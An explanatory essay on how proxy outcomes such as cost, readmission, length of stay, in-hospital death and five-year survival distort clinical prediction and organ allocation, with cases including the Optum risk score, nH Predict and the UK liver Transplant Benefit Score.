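When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The two teams then replaced the outcome variable with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and left the rest of the model as it was. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This was an experiment, and the researchers described the improved version as a goal for future development.

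In public, Optum was less accommodating. It called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, although its own analysis had produced the same results. In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive that the results were unlawful in the state "whether intentional or not". Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reported that they told the company to stop using the model or produce evidence against the study. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, objected that the study covered a single medical centre and that the hospital's use of the tool might be at fault. The national replication answers her first point, but only for the scores. Her second point is stronger, because another hospital might combine the score with other information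 and make better decisions.

The problem extended beyond one company. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used models by how accurately they predicted cost. The society and eight of the largest American health insurers declined to comment for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published an audit of a cost-based care-management score in live use during 2025 or 2026. Researchers have instead returned to the synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues released, which imitates the original patient records. Their findings can show how the old score went wrong, but not whether today's scores have the same fault.

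Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, converted the commercial score into a prediction of how many chronic conditions each patient would have. The average prediction, 1.35 conditions, nearly matched the observed average of 1.36. They then grouped patients with similar medical histories. In the sickest large group, a third of the data and mostly people with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, the score predicted 0.78 conditions too few. It predicted too many in every healthier group, so the errors nearly cancelled out in the overall average.

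The racial gap in the original comparison had two sources. First, the score underestimated how many conditions the sickest patients of both races had. This error affected Black patients more because about 49% of their records fell in the sickest group, against 33% of White patients' records. Second, within that group, the score underestimated the number of conditions by 0.61 more for Black patients than for White patients. A fairer outcome variable would therefore help very sick White patients as well.

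Modenesi and colleagues also trained one model on cost and another on chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions had no detectable racial gap within any group of similar patients, although a small gap of 0.13 conditions remained overall. The cost-trained model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, a flaw that checking race alone would have missed.

Modenesi and colleagues judged the health-trained model on the same outcome it had learned to predict, which partly explains its success. Under *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before use, a fair audit requires a measure of need that does not come from the training label and that a clinician could defend. If the result changes with the measure, the framework advises obtaining a better measure before drawing conclusions.

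Checking an outcome variable for bias can take little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method that identified the less biased outcome from 1,024 records, about 3% of those available. Hospitals may increasingly have to do this checking themselves. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, Runquist (2026) urges health system leaders to audit tools before buying them and to demand transparency from vendors, at a time when the federal government is narrowing its own requirements.

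### When late treatment looks like a relapse

Proxies based on the use of health services can also make patients look sicker than they are. Reading every patient's chart to see whether a cancer came back is slow, so researchers often infer recurrence from the treatments in billing and service records. In *Using Biased Proxy As Outcomes for Prediction Models*, a study presented at a conference of the health economics society ISPOR, Khor, Basu and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods in 175 people who had had surgery for colorectal cancer.

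Overall the proxy did well. When it indicated a recurrence, the chart agreed 85% of the time, and when it indicated none, the chart agreed 95% of the time. The errors were unevenly spread:

| Group | Indicated recurrences that were real | Five-year recurrence by proxy | Five-year recurrence by chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 37% | 37% |
| Black | 82% | 55% | 43% |
| Hispanic | 73% | 57% | 41% |

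One likely reason, found in the charts, is that some patients had received their first course of treatment late, and the proxy counted it as treatment for a cancer that had returned. A model trained on these labels would overestimate the risk of recurrence for Hispanic and Black patients, and might lead to them getting care they did not need. The sample included only about 44 Hispanic and 19 Black patients, so the exact figures are uncertain, and the difference between 82% and 90% could easily be due to chance.

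Patients who went without care had lower costs, which made them look healthier, and treatment that was delayed looked like a relapse. Reviewers can correct the recurrence labels by reading the charts, but no chart records a patient's need, so a hospital that stops using cost must still decide what to use instead.

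## What do readmission and length of stay measure?

An analyst can work out how long a patient stayed and whether they soon came back from the admission and discharge dates on every hospital bill, without reading any charts. Readmission and length of stay are therefore almost as easy to obtain as cost, and hospitals and insurers have used them as proxies for need, quality of care and readiness to go home.

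Thirty-day readmission owes much of its popularity to Medicare, the American public insurance scheme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. In *Rehospitalizations among Patients in the Medicare Fee-for-Service Program*, Jencks, Williams and Coleman (2009) found that about a fifth of Medicare patients who left hospital were back within 30 days. They put the cost of unplanned returns in 2004 at $17.4 billion. Congress then created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which since October 2012 has cut Medicare's payments to hospitals with too many readmissions. The cut can now reach 3%. The programme began with heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, and for each condition Medicare calculates

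excess readmission ratio = predicted readmissions / expected readmissions.

The predicted number reflects the hospital's own record as well as its patients' age, sex and illnesses. The expected number is what an average hospital would have with the same patients, so a ratio above 1 means the hospital did worse than average. *National Patterns of Risk-Standardized Mortality and Readmission After Hospitalization* reports that between 2009 and 2012, before the penalties began, hospitals' adjusted readmission rates for heart failure ranged from 17.1% to 30.7%, with a median of 22.9%.

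### What brings a patient back

A patient counts as readmitted only if she gets worse after going home, reaches a hospital, and meets a doctor there who admits her. Leaving aside planned returns, the readmission rate is roughly

d × s × a,

where d is the share of patients who get worse, s the share of those who come to hospital, and a the share of those whom the hospital admits.

The hospital's care affects d, but so do the severity of the illness, the price of medicines and whether anyone is at home to help. Poverty can raise or lower the rate, because it makes people more likely to get worse and less able to travel back. The last factor, a, depends partly on policy. A doctor can keep a patient overnight "under observation", which Medicare treats as outpatient care and does not count as a readmission. *Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge* (Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues,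 2019) found that readmissions for the penalised conditions fell between 2012 and 2015 while observation stays and emergency visits rose. Patients returned slightly more often when all three are counted together.

Very different hospitals can have the same readmission rate. Suppose that at one hospital 30% of patients get worse after discharge, 80% of those patients come back, and doctors admit 75% of those who return. At another, 20% get worse, all of them come back, and doctors admit 90%. Both hospitals have a readmission rate of 18%, although patients at the first were 50% more likely to get worse after discharge.

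Doctors who review readmissions one by one judge most of them unavoidable. *Proportion of hospital readmissions deemed avoidable* (van Walraven, Bennett and colleagues, 2011) covers 34 studies of such reviews. The median share judged avoidable was 27%, but the studies ranged from 5% to 79%, which suggests that reviewers disagree about what "avoidable" means. In *Preventability and Causes of Readmissions in a National Cohort of General Medicine Patients* (Auerbach, Kripalani and colleagues, 2016), pairs of doctors reviewed 1,000 readmissions at 12 academic hospitals and also judged 27% avoidable.

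That figure weakens the case for the penalties less than it appears to, because Medicare compares each hospital with an average one. Unavoidable readmissions don't distort that comparison as long as they are spread evenly across hospitals after adjusting for age, sex and illness. There is also good evidence that hospitals have some effect on readmission. *Hospital-Readmission Risk* (Krumholz, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied patients who had been admitted to two different hospitals within a year for similar problems, so each patient served as their own comparison. Their readmission rate was 2 percentage points higher after a stay in the worst-performing quarter of hospitals than after a stay in the best quarter. This effect is real, but small compared with the gap between 17% and 31%.

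### When a death improves the figures

Readmission has a further flaw as a measure of quality, because patients who die at home cannot return. Take two invented hospitals that each discharge 100 patients:

| Within 30 days | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Died at home | 10 | 2 |
| Others who were readmitted | 18 | 22 |
| Death or readmission | 28 | 24 |

Hospital A looks better than Hospital B on readmission but worse on death or readmission. A still looks better on readmission when patients who died are excluded, with a rate of 20% (18 of 90) compared with 22.4% (22 of 98) at B, even though five times as many patients died at A.

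The composite outcome reverses the order by counting a death as equal to a readmission, though few people would say the two are equally bad. Let a death count as w readmissions, so that w is 1 in the composite and 0 in a ranking by readmission alone. A's score is then 10w + 18 and B's is 2w + 22, so A is worse whenever w is greater than ½. Anyone who thinks a death is at least as bad as a readmission should therefore prefer B.

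In this example, any sensible weighting of deaths against readmissions ranks A and B in the same order. If A had 3 deaths and B had 2, A would be worse only if a death counted for more than four readmissions, and people could reasonably disagree about that. Medicare scores hospitals on deaths in a separate payment programme, so the relative weight of the two outcomes depends on how much each programme changes hospital payments.

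### Did the penalties raise mortality?

Critics feared that hospitals would avoid penalties by turning away patients who needed to come back. Wadhera and colleagues tested this in an earlier study, *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (2018), which covered about 8 million hospital stays from 2005 to 2015. They divided the decade into two periods before the law and two after it, and measured deaths within 30 days of discharge. For heart failure, the death rate rose by 0.27 percentage points between the two early periods, by 0.49 after the programme was announced and by 0.52 after the penalties began. For pneumonia, the rises were 0.04, 0.26 and 0.44. Deaths after heart attacks did not follow this pattern. If the penalties caused all of the extra rise for heart failure in the last period (0.52 minus 0.27, or 0.25 points), they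 led to about one additional death for every 400 discharges.

Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues used much the same Medicare records in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (2018) and came to the opposite conclusion. They followed monthly death rates from 2006 to 2014 and checked whether the trend changed when the programme was announced or took effect. The trend in readmissions shifted downwards at the announcement. Deaths after discharge had already been rising slowly for heart failure and pneumonia, and the rise did not steepen at either date. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, also reported in 2018 that readmissions had fallen and that it had found no sign of the programme increasing mortality.

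Both research teams agree that more heart failure patients were dying soon after discharge, but they disagree about whether the increase sped up. The answer depends on how one extends the earlier trend. The penalties applied to most large hospitals at the same time, so there is no unaffected group of similar hospitals to compare them with.

Part of the dispute is about which deaths to count. Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths within 45 days of admission and found no significant increase for any of the three conditions after the penalties began. Counting from discharge leaves out everyone who dies in hospital, so if hospitals started sending dying patients home or to a hospice sooner, deaths after discharge would rise even if nobody died any earlier. The count from admission is therefore the safer test of whether the programme caused deaths, and the case against the penalties is weak on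 that test. This result does not rule out harm to particular groups of patients.

Later work has not settled whether the readmission penalties harmed patients. *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States*, a review, describes a study by de Lancer Julnes and Choi of 124,287 Medicare records for heart failure, in which adjusted readmissions fell and adjusted deaths rose during the penalty years. For heart attacks, *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* instead found that the death rate among Black patients in the penalty period was 1.5 percentage points lower than projected from earlier trends, while the rate among White patients was about as projected. Readmissions followed similar trends in both groups, so readmission figures alone would not have shown the improvement. *Unplanned 30-day readmissions, comorbidity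 and impact on one-year mortality*, an Australian study, describes the debate over harm as ongoing.

### Should hospitals with poor patients get an allowance?

The excess readmission ratio originally did not account for poverty, and Medicare penalised hospitals with many poor patients more often. Since October 2018, under the 21st Century Cures Act, Medicare has sorted hospitals into five groups by the share of their patients who also qualify for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It judges each hospital against the median of its group.

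Supporters of an allowance argue that a hospital cannot give its patients a stable home or a relative with a car, and that a fine leaves it with less to spend on them. Opponents reply that an allowance excuses worse care. Suppose that 24% of poor patients return within 30 days and 16% of others do. If the whole eight-point gap comes from conditions at home, the allowance is fair. But if three of the eight points come from hospitals rushing poor patients through their discharge instructions, an allowance for the full gap also exempts hospitals from fines for those three points.

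Comparing poor and better-off patients within the same hospital helps separate the two explanations, since a gap inside one hospital cannot arise from poor people going to worse hospitals. The comparison doesn't show whether the hospital treats its poor patients worse. Medicare's compromise changes only the penalties and leaves the published readmission rates unadjusted for poverty. This seems sensible, because patients choosing a hospital need different information from officials setting a fine.

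De Lancer Julnes and Choi's results suggest that the effects of social disadvantage vary. People with heart failure in lower-income areas were more likely than those in richer areas both to return to hospital and to die. Non-White patients were 13% more likely than White patients to return but 15% less likely to die. Readmission and death would therefore give opposite answers about which racial group fared worse.

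### Length of stay and who gets help going home

Length of stay has similar weaknesses. People stay in hospital because they are ill, but also because they are waiting for a nursing home place or can't climb the three flights of stairs to their flat.

*Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) describes how analysts at the University of Chicago's hospital built a model to find patients who were likely to go home soon. To free beds, case managers would help those patients first, removing obstacles to their discharge. The analysts found that a patient's postcode improved the predictions. People from poorer, mostly Black neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so case managers using the model would have given priority to richer, mostly White patients. The team noticed the problem before putting the model to use.

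Removing the postcode would have only partly solved the problem, because the longer stays were in the labels and a model could have picked up the same pattern from other information, such as a patient's insurance. How the hospital planned to use the scores mattered at least as much. A hospital could use the same predictions to send case managers to the patients with the *longest* expected stays, who probably face more obstacles to discharge. That might free fewer beds in the short term, and the hospital would have to decide how much that mattered.

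### The dispute over nH Predict

The best-known case about length of stay involves nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which works for the insurer that pays for the stay. naviHealth manages care after hospital for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to ordinary Medicare, and UnitedHealth bought it in 2020. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool uses the experience of similar patients to estimate how long someone will stay in a skilled nursing facility, how much function they will regain and what help they will need afterwards.

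A length-of-stay estimate describes how long earlier patients stayed. It may be an accurate forecast but a poor guide to how long a new patient *should* stay, because earlier stays also depended on what families could manage and what insurers would cover. Even if every past stay had been the right length, the average would be too short for many patients.

The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth treated the forecast as a limit. Its lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, recounts that the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, after which the family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also cites internal documents, reported by the news site STAT, in which naviHealth set a 2023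 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The target would leave almost no room for clinical judgment if managers applied it to each patient, but would be looser if they applied it to averages.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. It says care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, use the tool's estimates to plan discharges and schedule reviews. According to the company, coordinators can approve further days, but only doctors can refuse them, and they do so without relying on the tool.

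Several widely repeated numbers are weaker evidence about the tool than they appear to be. One is its supposed "90% error rate". As Potter explains, the complaint bases this on the share of denials reversed on appeal, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information on the other 9,980. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the true share of wrong denials could be far below 90%. It could also be high, since many frail patients with good cases never appeal. More recently, Puresource News reported that the health department's inspector general found that insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's nursing home denials on appeal. Those denials were refusals of requests for admission, so the figure does not measure the accuracy of the forecasts of how long a stay will last.

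The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority's staff, is stronger evidence that denials increased. UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to Healthcare Dive's summary, and its rate for nursing homes rose ninefold. But naviHealth took over these reviews in July 2019, the same month UnitedHealth started using nH Predict, so the new reviewers, the tool, or both could have caused the increase. The overall rate also includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where naviHealth does not appear to use the tool, based on the evidence before the court.

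No court has yet decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed most of the claims but let two contract claims proceed. These concern whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. In March 2026, the same court's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether it was designed to replace doctors' decisions, but not the tool's data, rules or source code. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification, which would let them represent all affected members, and required the case to be ready for trial by December 2027. In a similar case, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's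 *Order* (2026) gave Humana until 13 January 2027 to respond on class certification.

Even a final judgment may not settle whether predicted length of stay is a fair measure of need, because the surviving claims are about who made the decisions. A doctor's refusal to give a patient more days could have complied with the contract even if the doctor misjudged what the patient needed.

### Four outcomes for sepsis

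Intensive care offers a direct test of what happens when a convenient hospital outcome replaces the one patients care about. Taylor, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Outcome Selection on the Performance of Prediction Models*, studied 52,184 admissions for suspected infection at 12 hospitals. From the same routine data they built separate models for four outcomes: death in hospital (4% of admissions), death within 30 days (7%), death within 90 days (11%), and a composite of death in hospital or more than 72 hours in intensive care (13%). They then tested the two hospital-based models on later deaths:

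| Model trained to predict | AUC for its own outcome | AUC for death within 30 days | AUC for death within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Death in hospital or long intensive care stay | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The composite model had the higher AUC on the composite outcome but the lower AUC on both later outcomes. A team that chose a model by its AUC on the composite outcome would therefore pick the one that was worse at identifying patients who would die within three months.

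The outcome labels may explain this. The composite occurred in 6,659 admissions, but only 2,030 of those ended in death in hospital. In the other 4,629, about 70%, the patient left hospital alive after a long stay in intensive care. The model was therefore learning mostly to predict the use of intensive care, which depends on beds and on doctors' decisions as well as on illness. At least 3,625 of the 5,655 deaths within 90 days happened after the patient had left hospital, so the hospital-based labels did not record them as deaths. Some of the fall in AUC may instead be because later deaths are harder to predict. Calibration also got worse, because a model whose predictions average 4% cannot give correct risks for an outcome that happens to 11% of patients.

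Hospital death can be an adequate proxy for later death when most patients who die do so before discharge. *Predicting one-year mortality of critically ill patients with early acute kidney injury* found that a model using information from admission predicted death in hospital and death within a year equally well. In that Finnish study, 72% of the deaths occurred in hospital, compared with at most 36% of the 90-day deaths in Taylor's. A second model, which used information from the third day, did noticeably worse among patients discharged alive (AUC 0.69).

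## Whose survival counts, and over how many years?

In Taylor's sepsis study, most deaths within 90 days happened after patients had left hospital, so a model with a longer horizon would have served those patients better. In transplantation, the choice of horizon can also affect who gets an organ. Since 2018, Britain has used a formula to rank most adults on the liver waiting list by how much longer each is likely to live with the liver on offer than without a transplant. The formula counts only the next five years, which critics say puts younger patients at a disadvantage.

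### Need, utility and benefit

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three aims for a liver scheme. It could offer each liver to the patient who would die soonest without it (*need*), to the patient who would live longest with it (*utility*), or to the patient whose life it would extend the most (*benefit*). These aims can favour three different people, as in this invented case:

| | Years of life without a transplant | Years of life with one | Years gained |
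|---|---|---|---|
| Patient D | ½ | 4 | 3½ |
| Patient E | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| Patient F | 2 | 14 | 12 |

D gets the liver under need, E under utility and F under benefit. Most countries rank patients by need, which keeps deaths on the waiting list low but may give livers to people who won't live long afterwards. Ranking by utility leaves the sickest to die and depends on forecasts of survival after a transplant, which doctors find hard to make. Ranking by benefit requires both those forecasts and forecasts of survival without a transplant.

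NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, set up a working group in 2013 to choose between schemes. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the current policy, the group had to find the one with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation for hospital staff, gives the results of a simulation with 1,287 patients and 629 donors from 2013:

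| Rule | Died, or became too ill to stay on the list | Total years of survival expected |
|---|---|---|
| Existing practice | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

The benefit rule performed best, but it resulted in the same number of deaths as the need rule and added only 75 years of survival, or 1.4%. The need rule alone achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement on existing practice. Part of that improvement may have come from offering livers nationally, which all three simulated rules did. Until 2018, each liver was offered first to a local transplant centre.

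### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

The working group chose benefit, and the resulting formula is the Transplant Benefit Score. When a liver becomes available from an adult donor who has died by brain-stem criteria, the steps are roughly these:

1. Patients in special groups get the first offers. They include people whose liver has suddenly failed and people who need several organs.
2. If none of them takes the liver, a computer picks one of two lists at random. With a probability of 90% it picks the list for chronic liver disease and liver cancer, and otherwise a list for rarer conditions, which ranks patients by waiting time.
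3. For each patient on the main list with a compatible blood group and a weight within 20 kg of the donor's, the computer predicts two survival curves. One shows the patient's chance of still being alive on each day without a transplant, and the other shows the same chance with this particular liver.
4. The score is the area between the two curves over five years.
5. The patient with the highest score gets the offer. If the patient's doctors decline it, the offer moves down the ranking.

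Let S₀(t) be the chance of being alive after t days without a transplant and S₁(t) the chance with one. Five years is about 1,826 days, so

score = ∫₀¹⁸²⁶ S₁(t) dt − ∫₀¹⁸²⁶ S₀(t) dt.

Each integral is the number of days the patient can expect to live within the five years. The score is therefore the expected number of days gained, and it can be negative for someone who would do better without the transplant.

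Several accounts describe the score differently. The British Liver Trust says it is the difference between a patient's chances of being alive in five years with and without a transplant. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues give a similar description in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* But a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, and the examples in the staff presentation have scores of 304, 690 and 764.

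The distinction affects the ranking. Suppose two patients would certainly survive five years with a transplant, but without one the first would die after three months and the second after four years. A score based on being alive at year five would treat them as equal, because a transplant raises both patients' chance of being alive then from 0 to 1. The actual score would be about 1,735 for the first and 365 for the second, because it gives more weight to preventing earlier deaths.

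*National Liver Offering Scheme*, the NHS Blood and Transplant technical paper behind the latest version of the formula, explains that the waiting-list model treats dying on the list and leaving it because of deteriorating health as the same event, so "survival" means avoiding both. The model is based on patients who joined the list between 2006 and 2016. Few of them were still waiting after two years, so the registry has little data on how long people live without a transplant in years three to five.

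The score determines who gets the liver in a minority of transplants. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, counts 6,623 transplants since the scheme began, including those for children and emergencies. Excluding the first wave of Covid-19, there were 2,389 cases in which a patient on the main list accepted a liver offered to them by name. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to transplant centres instead, and most centres give them to the patient in greatest need.

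### Why older patients score higher

Since younger people usually have more years to gain, one would expect a benefit score to favour them. Researchers tested this in 2024 with the records of 1,808 patients from Scotland's liver transplant unit in Edinburgh. The patients were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. Those aged 60 or over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49 on the usual measures of liver disease, with a median of 56 in both groups on the British scale, UKELD. The score nevertheless separated them:

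| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

(The scores differ slightly from the gaps between the survival figures because all of them are medians.)

The two age groups differ by only 26 days in predicted survival with a transplant, but by 598 days without one, so almost the whole difference in scores comes from the waiting-list model. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the post-transplant model contributes little because about 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, which puts nearly everyone's expected survival within that period at around four and a half years. As a result, the formula mostly measures need, although it was designed to measure benefit.

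In the Edinburgh modelling, some older patients scored high enough to make a liver offer likely even though their disease was too mild to qualify for the waiting list. Many younger patients had to become severely ill, with a UKELD above 60, to reach the same score. The American and continental European schemes the researchers examined did not prioritise patients by age.

The five-year limit hides most of what a young person stands to gain. Take an invented 30-year-old who would live 3 years without a transplant and 30 with one, and a 65-year-old who would live 1 year without and 12 with. If T₀ and T₁ are a patient's years of life without and with the transplant, the gain within a horizon of h years is

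min(T₁, h) − min(T₀, h).

| Horizon | Gain for the 30-year-old | Gain for the 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 | 4 |
| 10 years | 7 | 9 |
| 14 years | 11 | 11 |
| 20 years | 17 | 11 |
| No limit | 27 | 11 |

The 65-year-old gains twice as much as the 30-year-old over a five-year horizon, but less than half as much with no limit. The 30-year-old's gain becomes larger at 14 years, so extending the horizon from five years to ten would still favor the 65-year-old. A modest extension may therefore help younger patients less than its supporters hope.

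A longer horizon also wouldn't help if the waiting-list model is wrong about age. The Edinburgh researchers warn that biases in the waiting-list data may make the predictions inaccurate. If younger patients would really live for 500 days without a transplant rather than 861, the score understates how urgently they need one. Better data could correct that error, but whether years six to thirty should count is a value judgment that data can't settle.

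### The warning in 2015

Three years before the scheme began, a patient group wrote that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients", in comments that Narayanan and colleagues quote. It added that younger people lose more expected years of life when they die, and that a long wait does more harm to someone who has yet to build a career or a family.

The developers chose five years because data on longer survival were not readily available, the same kind of reason that led developers elsewhere to use cost in place of need. That reason is weaker now that more data have accumulated, as seven patient organisations point out in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They ask for more weight on survival beyond five years.

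The case for a lifetime score is strong for survival after a transplant, since doctors can now follow people who received livers almost twenty years ago. Lifetime survival without a transplant is harder to predict. Statisticians would need to estimate how a 30-year-old would fare for decades, and nearly all such patients have either had a transplant or died within a few years. They would have to rely on assumptions, though perhaps not very many, because few people with advanced liver disease live that long without a transplant.

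### Cancer patients and the 2022 revision

The formula uses separate waiting-list models for patients with and without liver cancer. Narayanan and colleagues report that it predicted *longer* survival without a transplant for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers a patient's score, so cancer patients rarely got a liver through the scheme in its first three years.

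A low average score for cancer patients may be reasonable. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, an American study, found that most cancer patients gained between 0.12 and 1.96 years of life over a five-year period, while most others gained between 2.48 and 3.45. The cancer patients mostly had better liver function at transplant. But among patients with the same liver function, except the very sickest, those with cancer gained more, and the British formula appears to have got this comparison backwards.

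One cause was that the developers had assigned all new patients an early year of joining the waiting list, 2006 for those without cancer and 2009 for those with it. Both waiting-list models took account of this year, and their predictions depended heavily on it. A second 2021 paper with the same main title, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, reports the statisticians' simulations. In ten simulations with different years and different sets of past patients, a cancer patient ranked first for between 2% and 24% of livers.

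Cancer patients made up 21% of the waiting list in the simulations. The working group rejected versions that put them first for fewer than 10% of livers, and also versions that put them first for more than 21%. One of the versions it rejected as too generous to cancer patients had the fewest predicted deaths of all:

| Version | Predicted deaths and removals | Total years of survival expected | Livers for which a cancer patient ranked first |
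|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 49 | 4,086 | 5% |
| Fewest deaths (rejected) | 42 | 3,725 | 23% |
| Recommended | 48 | 3,886 | 15% |

The recommended version had one fewer predicted death than the original, but 5% fewer expected years of survival. The group accepted the lost years to give cancer patients a fairer share. It also had doubts about the data behind the original predictions, so the figures are not precise, and the decision was about accuracy as well as fairness.

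NHS Blood and Transplant introduced the revised formula on 4 October 2022. The working group acknowledged that more livers would go to older people because cancer patients tend to be older. In the records for 2018–19, 44% of patients aged 17 to 39 received one of the livers in the study, compared with 54% of those aged 60 or over. In the simulation of the recommended version, the figures were 38% and 64%. The working group was thus willing to depart from maximum survival to help one disadvantaged group, although it let the disadvantage of younger patients grow.

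### Has the scheme saved lives?

The main argument for the score is that fewer people died while waiting. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues compared registry data from before and after the change. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell, patients lived longer after joining the list, and survival after transplant did not worsen.

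Later figures are less clear. In the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to the October 2025 monitoring report. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, though the pandemic disrupted transplants for part of that time. Even the early success is hard to credit to the score alone, because national offering began on the same day. The 2013 simulation suggests that a national scheme based on need would have prevented as many deaths.

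Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant has also disputed this claim. In a reply that Narayanan and colleagues print, a spokesperson said that over three financial years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score, and another 285 through other routes.

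The 133 transplants show that Trivedi's claim, taken literally, was wrong, but whether young adults had a fair chance also depends on how many were waiting and how ill they were. The 285 transplants are good news for those patients, but they mostly reflect how the other routes work. If doctors use those routes to help people whom the score ranks too low, as PSC Support says some have done, the total makes the score look better than it is.

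### Should age count?

Even if the predictions were perfect and covered a whole lifetime, people would still disagree about whether a young patient should come before an old one. For example, they could disagree about whether a liver should go to a 30-year-old with a second serious illness, who would gain 8 years from it, or to a 65-year-old who would gain 11.

On a *life-years* view, a year of life is worth the same whoever lives it, so the 65-year-old should get the liver. This view usually favours the young, but only because they usually have more time to gain. Its attraction is that it gets the most life out of each donated organ. Its cost is that anyone with a shorter life expectancy, for whatever reason, has a weaker claim. (Some health systems also weight each year by its quality, which raises further objections.)

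On the *fair innings* view, the 30-year-old should get the liver, because everyone should have the chance to live a reasonably full life and the 65-year-old has already had much more of that chance. The patient group made this argument in 2015 when it wrote that younger patients had not yet had the chance to live their lives. But it is difficult to say how long a full life is. If it is 70 years, a 71-year-old has a weaker claim than a 69-year-old, and it is hard to tell the 71-year-old that her death would matter less.

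Others hold that people have *equal claims* whatever their age, because each stands to lose all the life they have left. An allocation rule must then rest on something else, such as urgency, waiting time or a lottery. Giving priority to urgent patients is appealing because those who can wait may get a later liver, but this depends on a later liver coming. According to the scheme's own review, more than 70% of people on the list receive a transplant within a few years, but a young patient may not if sicker people with higher scores keep joining the list. One person quoted by the patient organisations waited over three years and was too ill to work by the second year.

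Trivedi told the Financial Times that patients also find the score unfair because younger people were often born with liver disease or developed it as children, whereas older people's disease more often comes from drinking. This is an argument about responsibility, and age is a poor guide to responsibility. The same argument would count against a 35-year-old who drank heavily and in favour of a 65-year-old with an inherited disease.

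The five-year score doesn't fit any of these views well. It leaves out most of the life-years a young patient could gain, and it gives patients no priority for having lived fewer years. Someone who believes patients have equal claims might welcome the five-year limit, since it stops a life expectancy of 30 more years from outweighing one of 12. But the score also uses age to predict who will die on the list, so a patient can rank lower just for being younger. That is defensible if the aim is to prevent deaths in the near future. This aim is reasonable, but it is narrower than the scheme's term for it, "benefit", suggests.

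Narayanan and colleagues list three remedies: collect better data, adjust the formula until recipients' ages match what society thinks fair, or stop using age. They dislike removing age, because deleting a sensitive input often fails to remove a bias and can make it worse. Also, if older patients die sooner on the waiting list, a formula that ignores age will let more of them die.

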